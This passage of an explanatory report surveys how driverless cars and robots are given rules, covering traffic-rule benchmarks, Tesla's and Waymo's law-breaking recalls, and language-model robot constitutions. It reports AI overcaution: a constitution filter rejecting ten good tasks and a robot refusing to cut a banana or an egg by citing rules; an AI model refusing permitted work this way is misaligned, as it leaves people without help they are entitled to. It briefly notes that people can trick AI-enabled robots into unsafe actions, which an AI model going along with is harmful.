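Strict ranking can also give odd results. If keeping clear ranks higher, passing one centimetre too close counts as worse than driving any distance on the wrong side of the line. Designers can soften this by giving two rules equal rank and adding their weighted scores, but then somebody has to choose the weights, as in a consequentialist robot. A rulebook also resembles such a robot in that the car predicts where each path will lead and scores the outcome. Unlike Arkin's governor, which blocks any shot that a prohibition covers, a rulebook has no absolute prohibitions. Censi and colleagues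 left them out because every option may be bad and the car still has to take one.

Their cars used about 15 rules in a limited area. They estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

### How well cars keep the rules in tests

*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 planners, the programs that choose a car's path, in a simulator with 34 signs from the Russian traffic code. Most of these signs have equivalents in other countries, from 84% in France to all of them in Turkey. Each of the 5,800 test scenes targets one rule. In some scenes, the shortest route to the destination is forbidden but a longer one is legal. A planner passes a scene only if it obeys the sign and reaches the destination.

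The eight standard planners passed between 2.9% and 9.0% of the scenes. The one with the lowest score reached its destination 73.7% of the time, so it would have looked quite good on a test that measured only arrivals. Nobody had given the standard planners explicit traffic rules, which makes their low scores less surprising. After the researchers added programmed rules, the same eight planners passed between 64% and 80% of the scenes.

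The researchers also trained one standard planner on examples of lawful driving, which raised its score from 5.9% to 72.3%. It broke the rule in only 3.4% of scenes, and in most of its failures it obeyed the sign but did not reach its destination. To check that it was responding to the signs, they hid what each sign meant in a sample of 580 scenes, and its score fell from 72.8% to 15.4%. This is good evidence for Prakken's third design, but the lawful examples came from the planners with programmed rules, so somebody still had to formalise the law first, as Prakken expected.

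The simulator identified each sign for the planners, so the test did not measure whether a car can read a muddy sign in the rain. The test also left out rules that have no sign and did not systematically combine several rules.

*Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes designs in which a language model receives the relevant traffic rules, separates legal requirements from safety advice and evaluates possible actions against them. Language models have trouble with combinations of rules, however. In *DriveCombo*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on multiple-choice questions about simulated street scenes, using traffic rules from five countries. The best model, GPT-5 pro, answered 86.9% of questions correctly when one rule applied. When one rule required an action and another forbade it, it scored 44.2%, compared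 with 25% for guessing. Human drivers scored over 98% on a sample of the questions.

Poor vision explains little of this, because GPT-5 pro scored only 47.4% on the conflicts even when it read descriptions of the scenes. Extra training, together with step-by-step reasoning and access to reference material, raised a much smaller model's score from 35.0% to 60.2%. Stronger models released since then may have closed some of the gap.

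Lin and colleagues left the traffic rules to the checker rather than the model, because describing three rules in the prompt made only a slight difference to the safety of the model's first suggestion. In 800 recorded city scenes, at least one of the model's three suggestions was safe 99.8% of the time on average. This figure covers only collisions, because many of the human drivers in the recordings had broken traffic rules and the researchers therefore left those rules out of the test.

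### Trolley dilemmas and the duty of care

Much of the ethical debate about driverless cars concerns dilemmas like the trolley problem, such as when a car must either hit a pedestrian or drive its passenger into a wall. Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford University, and others argue that traffic law and the duty of care already settle most of these supposed dilemmas.

On this view, a driver owes a duty of care to everyone on the road. If a pedestrian steps into the road, the car should brake hard. It may cross a solid line into an empty lane, since avoiding a person matters more than keeping to the lane. It owes a cyclist who is riding lawfully the same care as the pedestrian, so it may not swerve into the cyclist, and the designer does not have to decide whose life is worth more.

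Prakken reached a similar conclusion from Dutch law. If a car injures a pedestrian or cyclist in the Netherlands, its owner is liable unless the accident was beyond the driver's control, and courts seldom accept that excuse. They expect drivers to allow for other people's mistakes, for instance by slowing down near a bus stop. A driver who does this will rarely face a dilemma. Collenette and colleagues report that Prakken wanted researchers to work on safe, anticipatory driving rather than trolley problems.

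This is a strong argument about priorities, since cars approach bus stops every day and hardly ever have to choose whom to kill. It is a weaker argument that the law has the answers. In the closest Dutch case Prakken found, a driver swerved at night to avoid a deer and hit another car. The Supreme Court excused the driver, who had only an instant to react, because nobody could expect the driver to accept a real risk of serious injury. A court might be less forgiving of a programmer, who has months to decide and makes the choice for every car that runs the software.

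Censi and colleagues regard trolley problems as something a car may have to solve in a split second. In one experiment, they fed a car's planner false information that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving slowly towards it. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it could not avoid a crash. If it stayed in its lane, it would still be travelling at about 4 m/s on impact. Swerving into the opposite lane would give it more room to brake, so the impact would be gentler.

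The planner swerved when the rulebook treated all collisions alike. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side. Liability law can determine who is at fault in each crash, but that does not settle whether a car should accept a harder crash to avoid being at fault.

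The law leaves smaller choices open too, such as how much room to leave when passing a stopped vehicle. Censi and colleagues suggest that cars could learn this distance from local driving habits. They think the priorities that concern safety and liability should be set in national and global regulations after an informed public debate, not by engineers. They put human safety first in their own ranking and consider the order of everything below it open for discussion.

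## Driverless cars that break traffic law, and who answers for it

A driverless car follows both the traffic code and its maker's policies, which sometimes conflict. When it breaks the law, the company may have programmed it to, or the car may have misread the scene or put its instructions in the wrong order. The breach may also be one that most people would excuse, such as crossing a solid line to get round a fallen tree. A bystander can't always tell which of these happened, but each calls for a different remedy.

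### Tesla's rolling stop

In October 2020 Tesla sent a software update to drivers testing its Full Self-Driving Beta, a system that steers and brakes while a person at the wheel supervises. The update added a function called "rolling stop". When it was on, the car could go through an all-way stop, a junction where every road has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph without halting. American drivers must stop completely at these junctions, but many only slow to a crawl.

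Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for a rolling stop. The driver had to have enabled the function, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph. The car had to have detected no relevant moving cars near the junction, and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition was not met, the car came to a complete stop.

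This rule has little open texture apart from the words "relevant" and "sufficient", and a programmer could store it as a single defeater to the duty to stop, but no legislature had enacted that defeater. Tesla met the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss the function. On 20 January, fifteen months after releasing it, the company decided to recall 53,822 cars to disable it. Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths connected with the function. On the recall form, Tesla's entry for the cause of the defect describes the function working as designed.

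Formal verification would not have caught this, because the car followed the rule it was given, an organisational policy that contradicted the law. The company's choice also put its customers at risk, because a police officer who saw the car roll through would have ticketed the person who was still legally driving. That person had at least chosen to enable the function.

Removing a deliberate policy is easier than making a car obey the law. A year later, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with the same system. Fortune (2023) reported that the system could go straight from a turn-only lane, fail to stop completely and exceed speed limits. Tesla had already promised to disable the rolling-stop function, so these cars were presumably failing to stop fully for some other reason.

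### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. In Texas and Georgia, as elsewhere in the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped. Few traffic rules are clearer, and Waymo intended its cars to follow this one.

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo in Atlanta approached the right-hand side of a stopped school bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered round the front of the bus, close to the children getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA learned of this from a media report. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened, and it opened an investigation.

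According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software included features to stop the cars from holding up priority vehicles, which for Waymo included public buses and school buses. These features caused no harm around school buses until a new release, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road.

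The software therefore had two conflicting rules, one to stay stopped for a school bus and one not to obstruct it. The conflict did not show as long as the software never predicted an obstruction. A checker like those the York group built for care robots could have found it in advance if somebody had written both rules down. But a change to a prediction method triggered the conflict, so a team that rechecked only the rules after each update would have found nothing new.

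Waymo's repair was to rank the two, so that staying stopped for the bus came first. The main dates are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | A Waymo drives round a school bus in Atlanta. |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens its investigation. |
| 5–17 November 2025 | Waymo installs the repair on all affected cars. |
| 24 November 2025 | NHTSA asks Waymo about 19 incidents in Austin, Texas. |
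| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 cars. |
| 12 January 2026 | A repaired Waymo passes a school bus in Austin. |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the repair was adequate. |

Nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA knows the total number of incidents, which NHTSA's latest filing marks as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo's recall report mentions 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025, and no collisions. The Austin school district lists 19 incidents (not citations), including one in which the car pulled away while a student was crossing the street. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) adds six incidents recorded by schools in Atlanta.

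The Austin district had also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were being picked up and dropped off. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), NHTSA's head of defect investigations, asked the company whether it would comply. Waymo declined to do so because it believed the new software was good enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

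### After the repair

The incident of 12 January had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal board that investigates transport accidents, describes a Waymo with no passengers that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. The car then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After the assistant answered "No", the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

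The car had stopped correctly, then drove on because a person gave it false information. No ranking of rules protects against that, just as the hospital proofs could not protect a patient whose ventilator the robot failed to recognise. Waymo had put a human in the loop as a safeguard for doubtful cases, but here the human was wrong about something the car had treated cautiously.

In November 2026 NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished the repair, and it began a new inquiry covering 2,895 cars. The later incidents show that correcting the order of two rules was not enough to make the cars obey the law. They do not show that the repair made things worse or failed at its purpose, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the repair, the period after it was longer, and some of the later incidents may have had causes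 like the one in January. Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March.

Waymo has had similar trouble with roadworks. In June 2026 it recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis after at least 13 had driven into highway construction zones, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). A letter from NHTSA describes cars that could enter a closed section of freeway and continue at speed. The planned remedy was software to detect and avoid construction zones, which suggests that the cars had trouble recognising a closure, not that they lacked a rule against driving through one.

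### Fitting in with other drivers

Late in 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Waymo's cars had become noticeably more assertive. A manager at the company told the newspaper that Waymo needed the change to operate on a large scale in a city as busy as San Francisco. Much assertive driving is legal, such as edging into a gap or moving off promptly at a green light. A car that waits for a perfect gap can hold up the traffic behind it.

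Some local driving habits, such as the rolling stop, are illegal. The features behind the school bus incidents were also originally meant to be considerate to other drivers, since a bus driver would normally be glad if a robotaxi got out of the way.

Tesla had programmed its exception as a named function, so the company could switch it off once regulators raised it. A car that has learned to roll through stop signs by imitating human drivers has no such function to disable. Engineers would have to notice the habit in testing, retrain the car, and test it again. Manufacturers that train their cars on local driving habits therefore need to decide which habits to exclude, and the obvious ones to exclude first are those that break traffic law.

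### Exceptions written by lawmakers

Lawmakers have already written exceptions for many of the cases in which breaking a traffic rule would be justified. Rule 129 of the British Highway Code forbids drivers to cross a solid white line on their side of the road, but lets them cross, if the road is clear, to pass a stationary vehicle or to overtake a bicycle, horse or road maintenance vehicle travelling at 10 mph or less. A car that uses this exception does not break the law. It needs only to have the exception among its rules, as a defeater, and sensors good enough to detect that the road is clear.

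California has a much broader exception for driverless cars. The state Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to certify that its system is designed to obey the Vehicle Code and local ordinances "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of people in the car or other road users. The manufacturer must also promise to update the software by the date any change in traffic law takes effect.

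This wording would cover swerving over a solid line to avoid hitting a child, but it would be hard to apply to the rolling stop, which saved time and made nobody safer. Tesla's system was outside these rules anyway, because they don't apply to cars that a person supervises. A car stuck behind a parked van is a harder case. Waiting is usually safe, so driving around the van would require either a specific exception like the British one or an argument that staying stopped in the lane had itself become dangerous. The meaning of "necessary" is unclear in borderline cases, and the company's programmers have to interpret it before any court does.

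### Tickets for cars without drivers

A robotaxi has no equivalent of the operator who signed for each mission of Arkin's armed robot. Police officers write traffic tickets to drivers, so for some time California's officers had no good way to penalise a driverless car. Such cars had broken the rules of the road and, in the Miami Herald's words, "gotten away with it".

Since 1 July 2026, officers in California have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when they see a driverless car commit an apparent traffic violation. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the procedure. The officer may tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming, then leave it in the car with the registration papers or hand it to someone the company sends. The manufacturer must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours.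 An officer who reasonably believed the car was putting people at risk of injury can mark the notice for priority review, which shortens the limit to 24 hours.

The notice carries no fine. According to a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2026), the DMV investigates and decides what the company must fix, and may restrict, suspend or revoke the company's permit if it cannot do so. A company can also lose its permit for failing to forward a notice, which matters because the system relies on companies to report their own violations.

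In these cases, the threat of losing a permit is a better deterrent than a fine. Austin's school district issued $300 tickets, so ticketing all 19 incidents on its list would have come to $5,700, a negligible sum for a company the size of Alphabet. Losing access to a city would cost it far more, and that penalty falls on the organisation that can change the software.

The California DMV can restrict a driverless car company without closing it down. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes powers to limit a fleet's size, location and speed, and the weather it may operate in. Local emergency officials can also declare a zone closed to driverless cars, and the companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. This is a new sort of traffic rule because an official sends it straight to the company,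 so no car has to recognise a cone or a hand signal.

California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November 2026. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes two incidents that led to the ban. Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The department said that Waymo's cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo replied that the incidents on Highway 101 had caused no collisions or injuries, and it restricted its freeway driving in other markets while it reviewed the cars' performance.

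### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 establishes who is answerable for a self-driving car before it goes on the road. Each car must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually its manufacturer or software developer, which answers for how the car drives itself. A person in the car who could take over is known as the user-in-charge. They cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives while it is driving itself, but they remain responsible for such things as insurance. On journeys with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator takes on further duties. Regulators can fine these companies, order them to correct a fault, or withdraw their authorisation. It is a crime for the companies to give false or misleading information about safety. The Act needs detailed regulations before it can work in full, which in 2025 the government was aiming to achieve in the second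 half of 2027.

To be authorised, a car must be able to travel safely and legally. Ministers must write a statement of safety principles, designed to ensure that self-driving cars are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. British courts already convict drivers of careless driving if they fall below the standard of a competent and careful driver, so judges and juries have plenty of practice in applying that standard to people. Applying it to software is harder, because a regulator authorising a car has to judge thousands of future journeys at once.

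A careful and competent driver is a higher standard than the average driver. This matters in the Austin case, where five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The robotaxi might compare well with those drivers, but a careful and competent driver would have waited.

Under the Act, a car travels "legally" if the risk of its committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. California excuses a breach if there was a safety reason, while the British test allows breaches for any reason if they are rare enough. A regulator then has to decide what to count. Waymo received its 12 citations within about seven weeks, during which its fleet would have driven around 14 million miles. That is roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles, but hardly any of those miles involved a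 school bus. A better measure would be the share of stopped school buses that the cars passed illegally. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus.

A function such as Tesla's rolling stop should fail the British test no matter how few crashes it causes, because a car using it will commit an infraction at every clear junction that meets the function's conditions.

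### Can obeying the law be dangerous?

Manufacturers have a serious argument for departing from the letter of the law, because other road users expect a car to behave as cars usually do. If a car stops where other drivers roll through, the driver behind may hit it, and if it does not cross a line, it may block an ambulance. Excessive caution can also cause trouble, as when Californian police stopped a Google car for driving too slowly. California accepts this argument in its safety exception.

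The argument does little to justify the cases in which companies have actually broken the law. Tesla's seven conditions describe when a rolling stop seemed harmless, and none describes a situation in which a full stop would be dangerous. A full stop is most likely to surprise a driver close behind, but the function was meant to work only when no relevant moving cars were near the junction. The Waymos at the school buses would have endangered nobody by waiting.

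The reply to the manufacturers is that lawmakers should decide when cars may break traffic rules. A driver who rolls through a stop sign makes a private decision and risks a ticket, but a company that programs 53,822 cars to do the same has in effect amended the traffic code for all of them, without a debate, a vote or the knowledge of the people crossing those junctions. Those people bear part of the risk, while the company and its customers benefit from faster journeys.

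Lawmakers are slow and can't foresee every obstacle, such as a fallen tree. Waymo operates in 15 American cities, under the laws of several states, and it could not wait for each legislature to consider each unusual situation. It therefore makes sense to treat emergencies differently from standing policies. In an emergency, a car has to act at once under a general exception like California's, and officials can review its decision afterwards. A company that wants its cars to routinely break a rule has months to ask for a change in the law, and if lawmakers refuse, the cars should follow the rule. This would sometimes slow the cars down and irritate the drivers behind them.

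Regulators can police that boundary only if they know the policies. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo under what circumstances its cars may pass a stopped school bus, and whether the company believed its approach was lawful. By then the cars had been passing buses for more than two months. If regulators asked every manufacturer for its intended exceptions to traffic law before a release, they could object to something like the rolling stop before any car used it.

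## Robots given written rules in plain language

Tesla's engineers reduced their rolling stop to seven conditions that software could test, and somebody had to translate the rules in a similar way for nearly every robot described so far. Engineers can skip this step if a language model controls the robot. Such a model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can apply a rule written in English to a written description of a scene, and a vision-language model can apply it to a camera image. The engineer puts the list of rules, called a robot constitution, in front of every request to the model.

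A hospital could give a robot its morphine policy by pasting in the paragraph its nurses already read, and could change the policy later by editing a text file.

### AutoRT's office robots

Google DeepMind tried this on a large scale in a project that Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) describe in *AutoRT*. Over seven months, 53 robots, with more than 20 working at once at the busiest times, made about 77,000 attempts at tasks in four office buildings where people were also moving around. The aim was to collect varied data for training later robots, so the robots had to find their own things to do. Their constitution had four layers:

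| Layer | What it contained |
|---|---|
| Foundational rules | A modified version of Asimov's laws |
| Safety rules | Leave people and animals alone, and avoid sharp or fragile objects and electrical equipment. |
| Embodiment rules | Do not attempt anything too heavy for the robot or anything that needs two arms. |
| Guidance rule | Follow the human's command, if there is one. |

AutoRT applied the constitution twice in each round of work:

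1. The robot drove to a spot near some objects, and a vision-language model described the scene.
2. A language model received the constitution and the description, and proposed a list of tasks.
3. A second request, which also included the constitution, asked a language model to reject each task or assign it to a method. The methods were a person operating the robot remotely, a scripted program for picking things up, and a learned control model called RT-2.
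4. The system chose one of the accepted tasks at random, and the robot attempted it.

Like Arkin's governor, the second check comes between a proposal and an action. The constitution affected only the choice of task, not how the arm moved, and the scripted program carried out about 95% of the attempts.

To find out what the rules changed, Ahn and colleagues set up five awkward scenes containing people, sharp items and lifelike toy animals. They counted how many of the tasks that came out were both safe and feasible:

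| Request for proposals | Without a filter | With a filter that used the constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Without the constitution | 9 of 50 (18%) | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| With the constitution | 35 of 50 (70%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |

The rules clearly helped, most of all when the system applied them at both steps. Even then, the filter let through five unsuitable tasks and rejected ten good ones.

In 64 ordinary scenes, the model proposed 259 tasks, of which 31 were unsuitable. The filter caught 17 of these. The other 14 were all meant for remote operation, and the human operators refused to do them. Ahn and colleagues say that prompting a language model does not guarantee it will follow the prompt. They had one person watch every three to five mobile robots and added conventional safety controls that did not depend on the language model.

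### Rules made from pictures of danger

AutoRT's designers wrote its constitution by hand, so it covered only the dangers they thought of, like the York group's rules for care robots. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the same company had a model look for dangers instead.

The researchers began with ordinary images of homes and offices, recorded by robots and by people wearing head-mounted cameras. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model, to suggest an edit that would make each scene riskier, such as adding a small child beside the robot or a chainsaw on the table. An image generator made the edit. Gemini then generated several contexts for the new picture, good, neutral and bad instructions for each context, and rules to prevent the bad ones. The chainsaw picture led to the rule "I shall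 never point a running chainsaw at any living being". The contexts matter because picking up the chainsaw may be right for a demolition robot but is wrong for a robot butler clearing the table.

The researchers also used reports of injuries treated in about 100 American hospitals, including one about a mother who gave her ten-year-old a teaspoon of synthetic dye by mistake. Gemini used these reports to write scenarios with safe and unsafe instructions. In one, a school caretaker has just mopped the hallway, the students are about to change classes, and the unsafe instruction is to leave without putting up warning signs. The rules in the main robot constitutions came from the pictures, so the test questions based on injury reports checked whether those rules worked for dangers from a different source.

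A merging program then went through the long list of rules. It added a rule to the constitution only if the constitution did not already cover it and the rule created no ethical conflict.

Finally, the model amended the rules. It generated a situation in which a rule would go wrong, wrote an amendment, and repeated the process. This automated the search for defeaters, which the York group's stakeholders had to find by discussion. Asimov's first law, for example, would stop a robot surgeon from performing a life-saving operation, because surgery injures the patient. The amendment required the robot to minimise harm. It replaced an absolute prohibition with an instruction to weigh harms, rather than just adding an exception, which moves the rule some way towards consequentialist machine ethics.

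Amendment also makes rule sets longer. Ten rounds of it expanded one constitution of 128 rules from 12,520 characters to 297,982, or roughly 50,000 words. People can read each sentence, unlike a page of deontic logic, but few hospital managers would read a rulebook that long before approving it.

### How the constitutions scored

Sermanet and colleagues tested 339 constitutions on their ASIMOV benchmark. For each question, Gemini 1.5 Pro received a context and an instruction, often with a picture, and judged whether the instruction violated the constitution. The score is the percentage of answers that agreed with human judgements of whether the instruction was undesirable.

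They also ran the test in a reversed mode. They told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still obey its constitution, to see how much guidance the text itself provided. Some of the results were:

| Constitution | Normal mode | Reversed mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Hippocratic Oath | 85.6% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
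| "Good Person", a short human-written text, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules | 85.6% | 63.4% | 74.5% |
| The same 128 rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline result is the 84.3% in the bottom row, compared with 58.6% with no constitution. Most of that difference comes from the reversed mode, in which a model without rules had no other guidance. In normal mode, the same constitution improved the score by only 4.1 percentage points. The three-word constitution "Do no harm" scored 86.3%, and the amended "Good Person" text beat the 50,000-word rulebook.

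Even the gain of 4.1 points is uncertain. The model without a constitution had no text to check the instruction against, so the researchers asked it whether the instruction was undesirable. They acknowledge that this question was more ambiguous and put that model at a disadvantage.

Adding text to the rules did not always help. Ten rounds of amendment lowered the score of Asimov's laws in normal mode from 85.1% to 81.5%. On the injury questions, a constitution of six generated rules raised Gemini's score from 89.7% to 94.7%, while Asimov's laws lowered it to 87.6%.

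The long constitution's advantage in reversed mode is still informative. A model needs some idea of goodness to apply "be a good person", but hardly any to apply "do not leave the fenced area". Specific rules therefore depend less on the model's existing values, and institutional rules tend to be specific.

These tests only required the model to recognise bad instructions it was given, and no robot moved. A working robot also has to notice dangers that nobody mentions and follow its rules until the job is done. The human judgements recorded what people found undesirable, which may differ from what an institution forbids. For example, a robot could break a hospital ward's policy even if it agreed with nearly everyone about whether a patient deserves more morphine.

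The researchers also let people try the system on a live video call. It correctly approved cutting a banana and objected to using the knife on a hand. On another occasion, however, it refused to approve cutting the banana, citing a rule about fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg, citing a rule against harming living things. The researchers attributed the first refusal to a lack of common sense and the second to a moral question on which people disagree. Both are problems of open texture. A programmer who encodes "fragile" has to decide in advance what it covers, whereas the model decides case by case and may decide differently next time.

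One generated rule prohibited the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision. This would be absurd in most offices, but Sermanet and colleagues point out that a healthcare establishment might want it. They want people to review and edit the rules for each place where a robot works, and do not recommend a universal constitution. Once a hospital has reviewed, edited and adopted the rules, they are an organisational policy.

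### Newer tests and newer models

The second version of the benchmark tested rule-following more directly. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave models a picture and a written limit. For example, the robot may lift up to 10 kg with one arm, must use both arms for anything from 10 to 20 kg, and may not lift anything heavier. The model then had to point to the objects it could handle, and pointing to a forbidden one counted as breaking the rule.

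The models broke the rule in between 38.6% and 75% of cases. In written scenarios, the three leading models identified the likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. They did worse with video, where GPT-5's accuracy was 40 percentage points lower than with text. To apply the weight limit, a model must judge from a picture how heavy a box is, so it can understand the rule and still break it. Arkin's governor and the hospital proofs had the same weakness.

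Training helped a good deal. The researchers trained a robotics model on 200 examples that showed it how to list every object in the picture and mark each one as allowed or not before answering. It then broke the rules less often than any of the other models, and its reasoning was half as long.

These scores are already out of date. In July 2026 Google released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's work and hands the movements over to other software. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report large gains in following safety instructions and detecting people, and say that the model stopped a humanoid robot when someone came near and resumed work once the area was clear. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, gives these figures from Google's chart:

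| Model | Follows safety instructions | Detects people within a metre |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

The newer robotics model scored 97.9% on safety instructions, double the score of its predecessor, which was only a few months old. That is impressive for a test but low for a robot that works all day. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes tasks that involve hundreds of decisions. If a safety rule covered 100 of them and the robot got each one right 97.9% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete the task without a violation only 12% of the time (0.979¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.12). Real tasks should go better than this, since most decisions are easier than test questions, but the test score alone is not enough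 to tell how much better.

Google also introduced a third set of tests, ASIMOV-Agentic, for models that direct other software. These tests measure whether a model refuses an unsafe action, recognises that a task is impossible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure. They bring the benchmark closer to the work of a planning robot. But *ARC* (2026), which proposes a compliance scheme for robots, objects that ASIMOV-Agentic does not address what a particular robot is authorised to do at a particular site. A hospital would still have to write its own tests to check whether a robot follows the hospital's morphine policy.

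Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), which sets out intended uses, bars people from using the model for safety-critical work in settings such as healthcare and transportation. The company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* likewise warns that an earlier model's ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

### Measuring compliance instead of proving it

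A rule in plain language can cover situations that its authors never considered. A robot that ran Welsh's sleeping-tablet rule as code would wake patients to give them their tablets unless a programmer had foreseen the problem. A language model probably would not wake them, because its training text contains plenty about why people take sleeping tablets. It can also handle a user who is half dressed and fairly distressed, while the logical version of the curtain rule had no category for such a user.

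But no available method can prove that a language model will follow its constitution, as the York group's tools can prove that a design for a care robot obeys its rules. Engineers have to run trials and count the violations. If *p* is the true rate of violations and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

If a robot breaks a rule with probability *p* on each decision, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* independent trials falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. To be reasonably confident that a robot breaks a rule less than once in 10,000 decisions, engineers would therefore need about 30,000 trials without a violation. The result would hold only for situations like the ones they tried, and they would have to start again if they changed the model, and perhaps even if they reworded the rule.

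Conflicts between rules are also harder to notice when the rules are written in plain language. A driverless car's rulebook explicitly ranks its rules, but a constitution may contain an unnoticed conflict that the model is left to resolve in its own way. Sermanet and colleagues list such conflicts among the limitations of their generated constitutions. Language models score poorly on conflicting traffic rules, which suggests that designers should not leave the ranking to the model.

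Designers can combine methods. A hospital could copy Lin and colleagues' design for cars and have a separate program veto a language model's unsafe suggestions. The limit on a morphine dose is a number, so a cabinet lock that no language model can open should enforce it, while a rule like "Do not disturb patients unnecessarily" belongs in the constitution because no useful formula captures it.

### Why safe chatbots do not make safe robots

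Companies have put a lot of work into training chatbots to refuse harmful requests. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), a *Science Robotics* paper from the University of Pennsylvania, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, argues that this caution does not carry over well enough to robots that run on the same models.

Their main reason is that a robot's instructions are mostly harmless in themselves and become dangerous because of what is in the room. A chatbot, by contrast, can treat a request for bomb-making instructions as dangerous whoever asks and wherever they are. In Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), the senior author, George Pappas, gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine if it goes into a mug but not if it goes onto someone's hand. A model that has learned to recognise bad requests would not flag the words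 "pour the water".

Older robots avoided this problem by working in predictable places, where they could shut down when they reached a fixed limit. Shutting down is much less useful in a home, where the robot has to work close to people and a sudden stop may do harm, for example while it is helping someone out of a chair.

Some evidence suggests that chat training falls short. Researchers gave language models control of robots and told them personal details such as a user's nationality or religion. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) reports that every model they tested was prone to discrimination and failed critical safety checks. Newer models may well do better, as they have on Google's tests. Robey and colleagues also warn that people can trick AI-enabled robots into taking unsafe actions.

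They propose three defences: clearer written constitutions, safety checks at several stages of the system, and training data that includes safety information. AutoRT had the first two in 2024, and Jindal and colleagues showed in 2025 that the third can work with very few examples. But a constitution supplies only the rule, and the robot must still recognise when it applies, for example by seeing that there is a hand under the kettle.

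### Rules or reasons

In January 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, replaced its constitution's list of separate principles with an explanation of why Claude should behave in certain ways. *Claude's new constitution* keeps firm rules for some cases where the stakes are especially high. Anthropic uses the document in training, whereas AutoRT's designers put their rules in the prompt.

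In May 2026 the company published *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues), which tested how well such training carries over to new situations. Training older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced the models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Training a model on cases that closely resembled the test improved its results on that test but not in separate audits.

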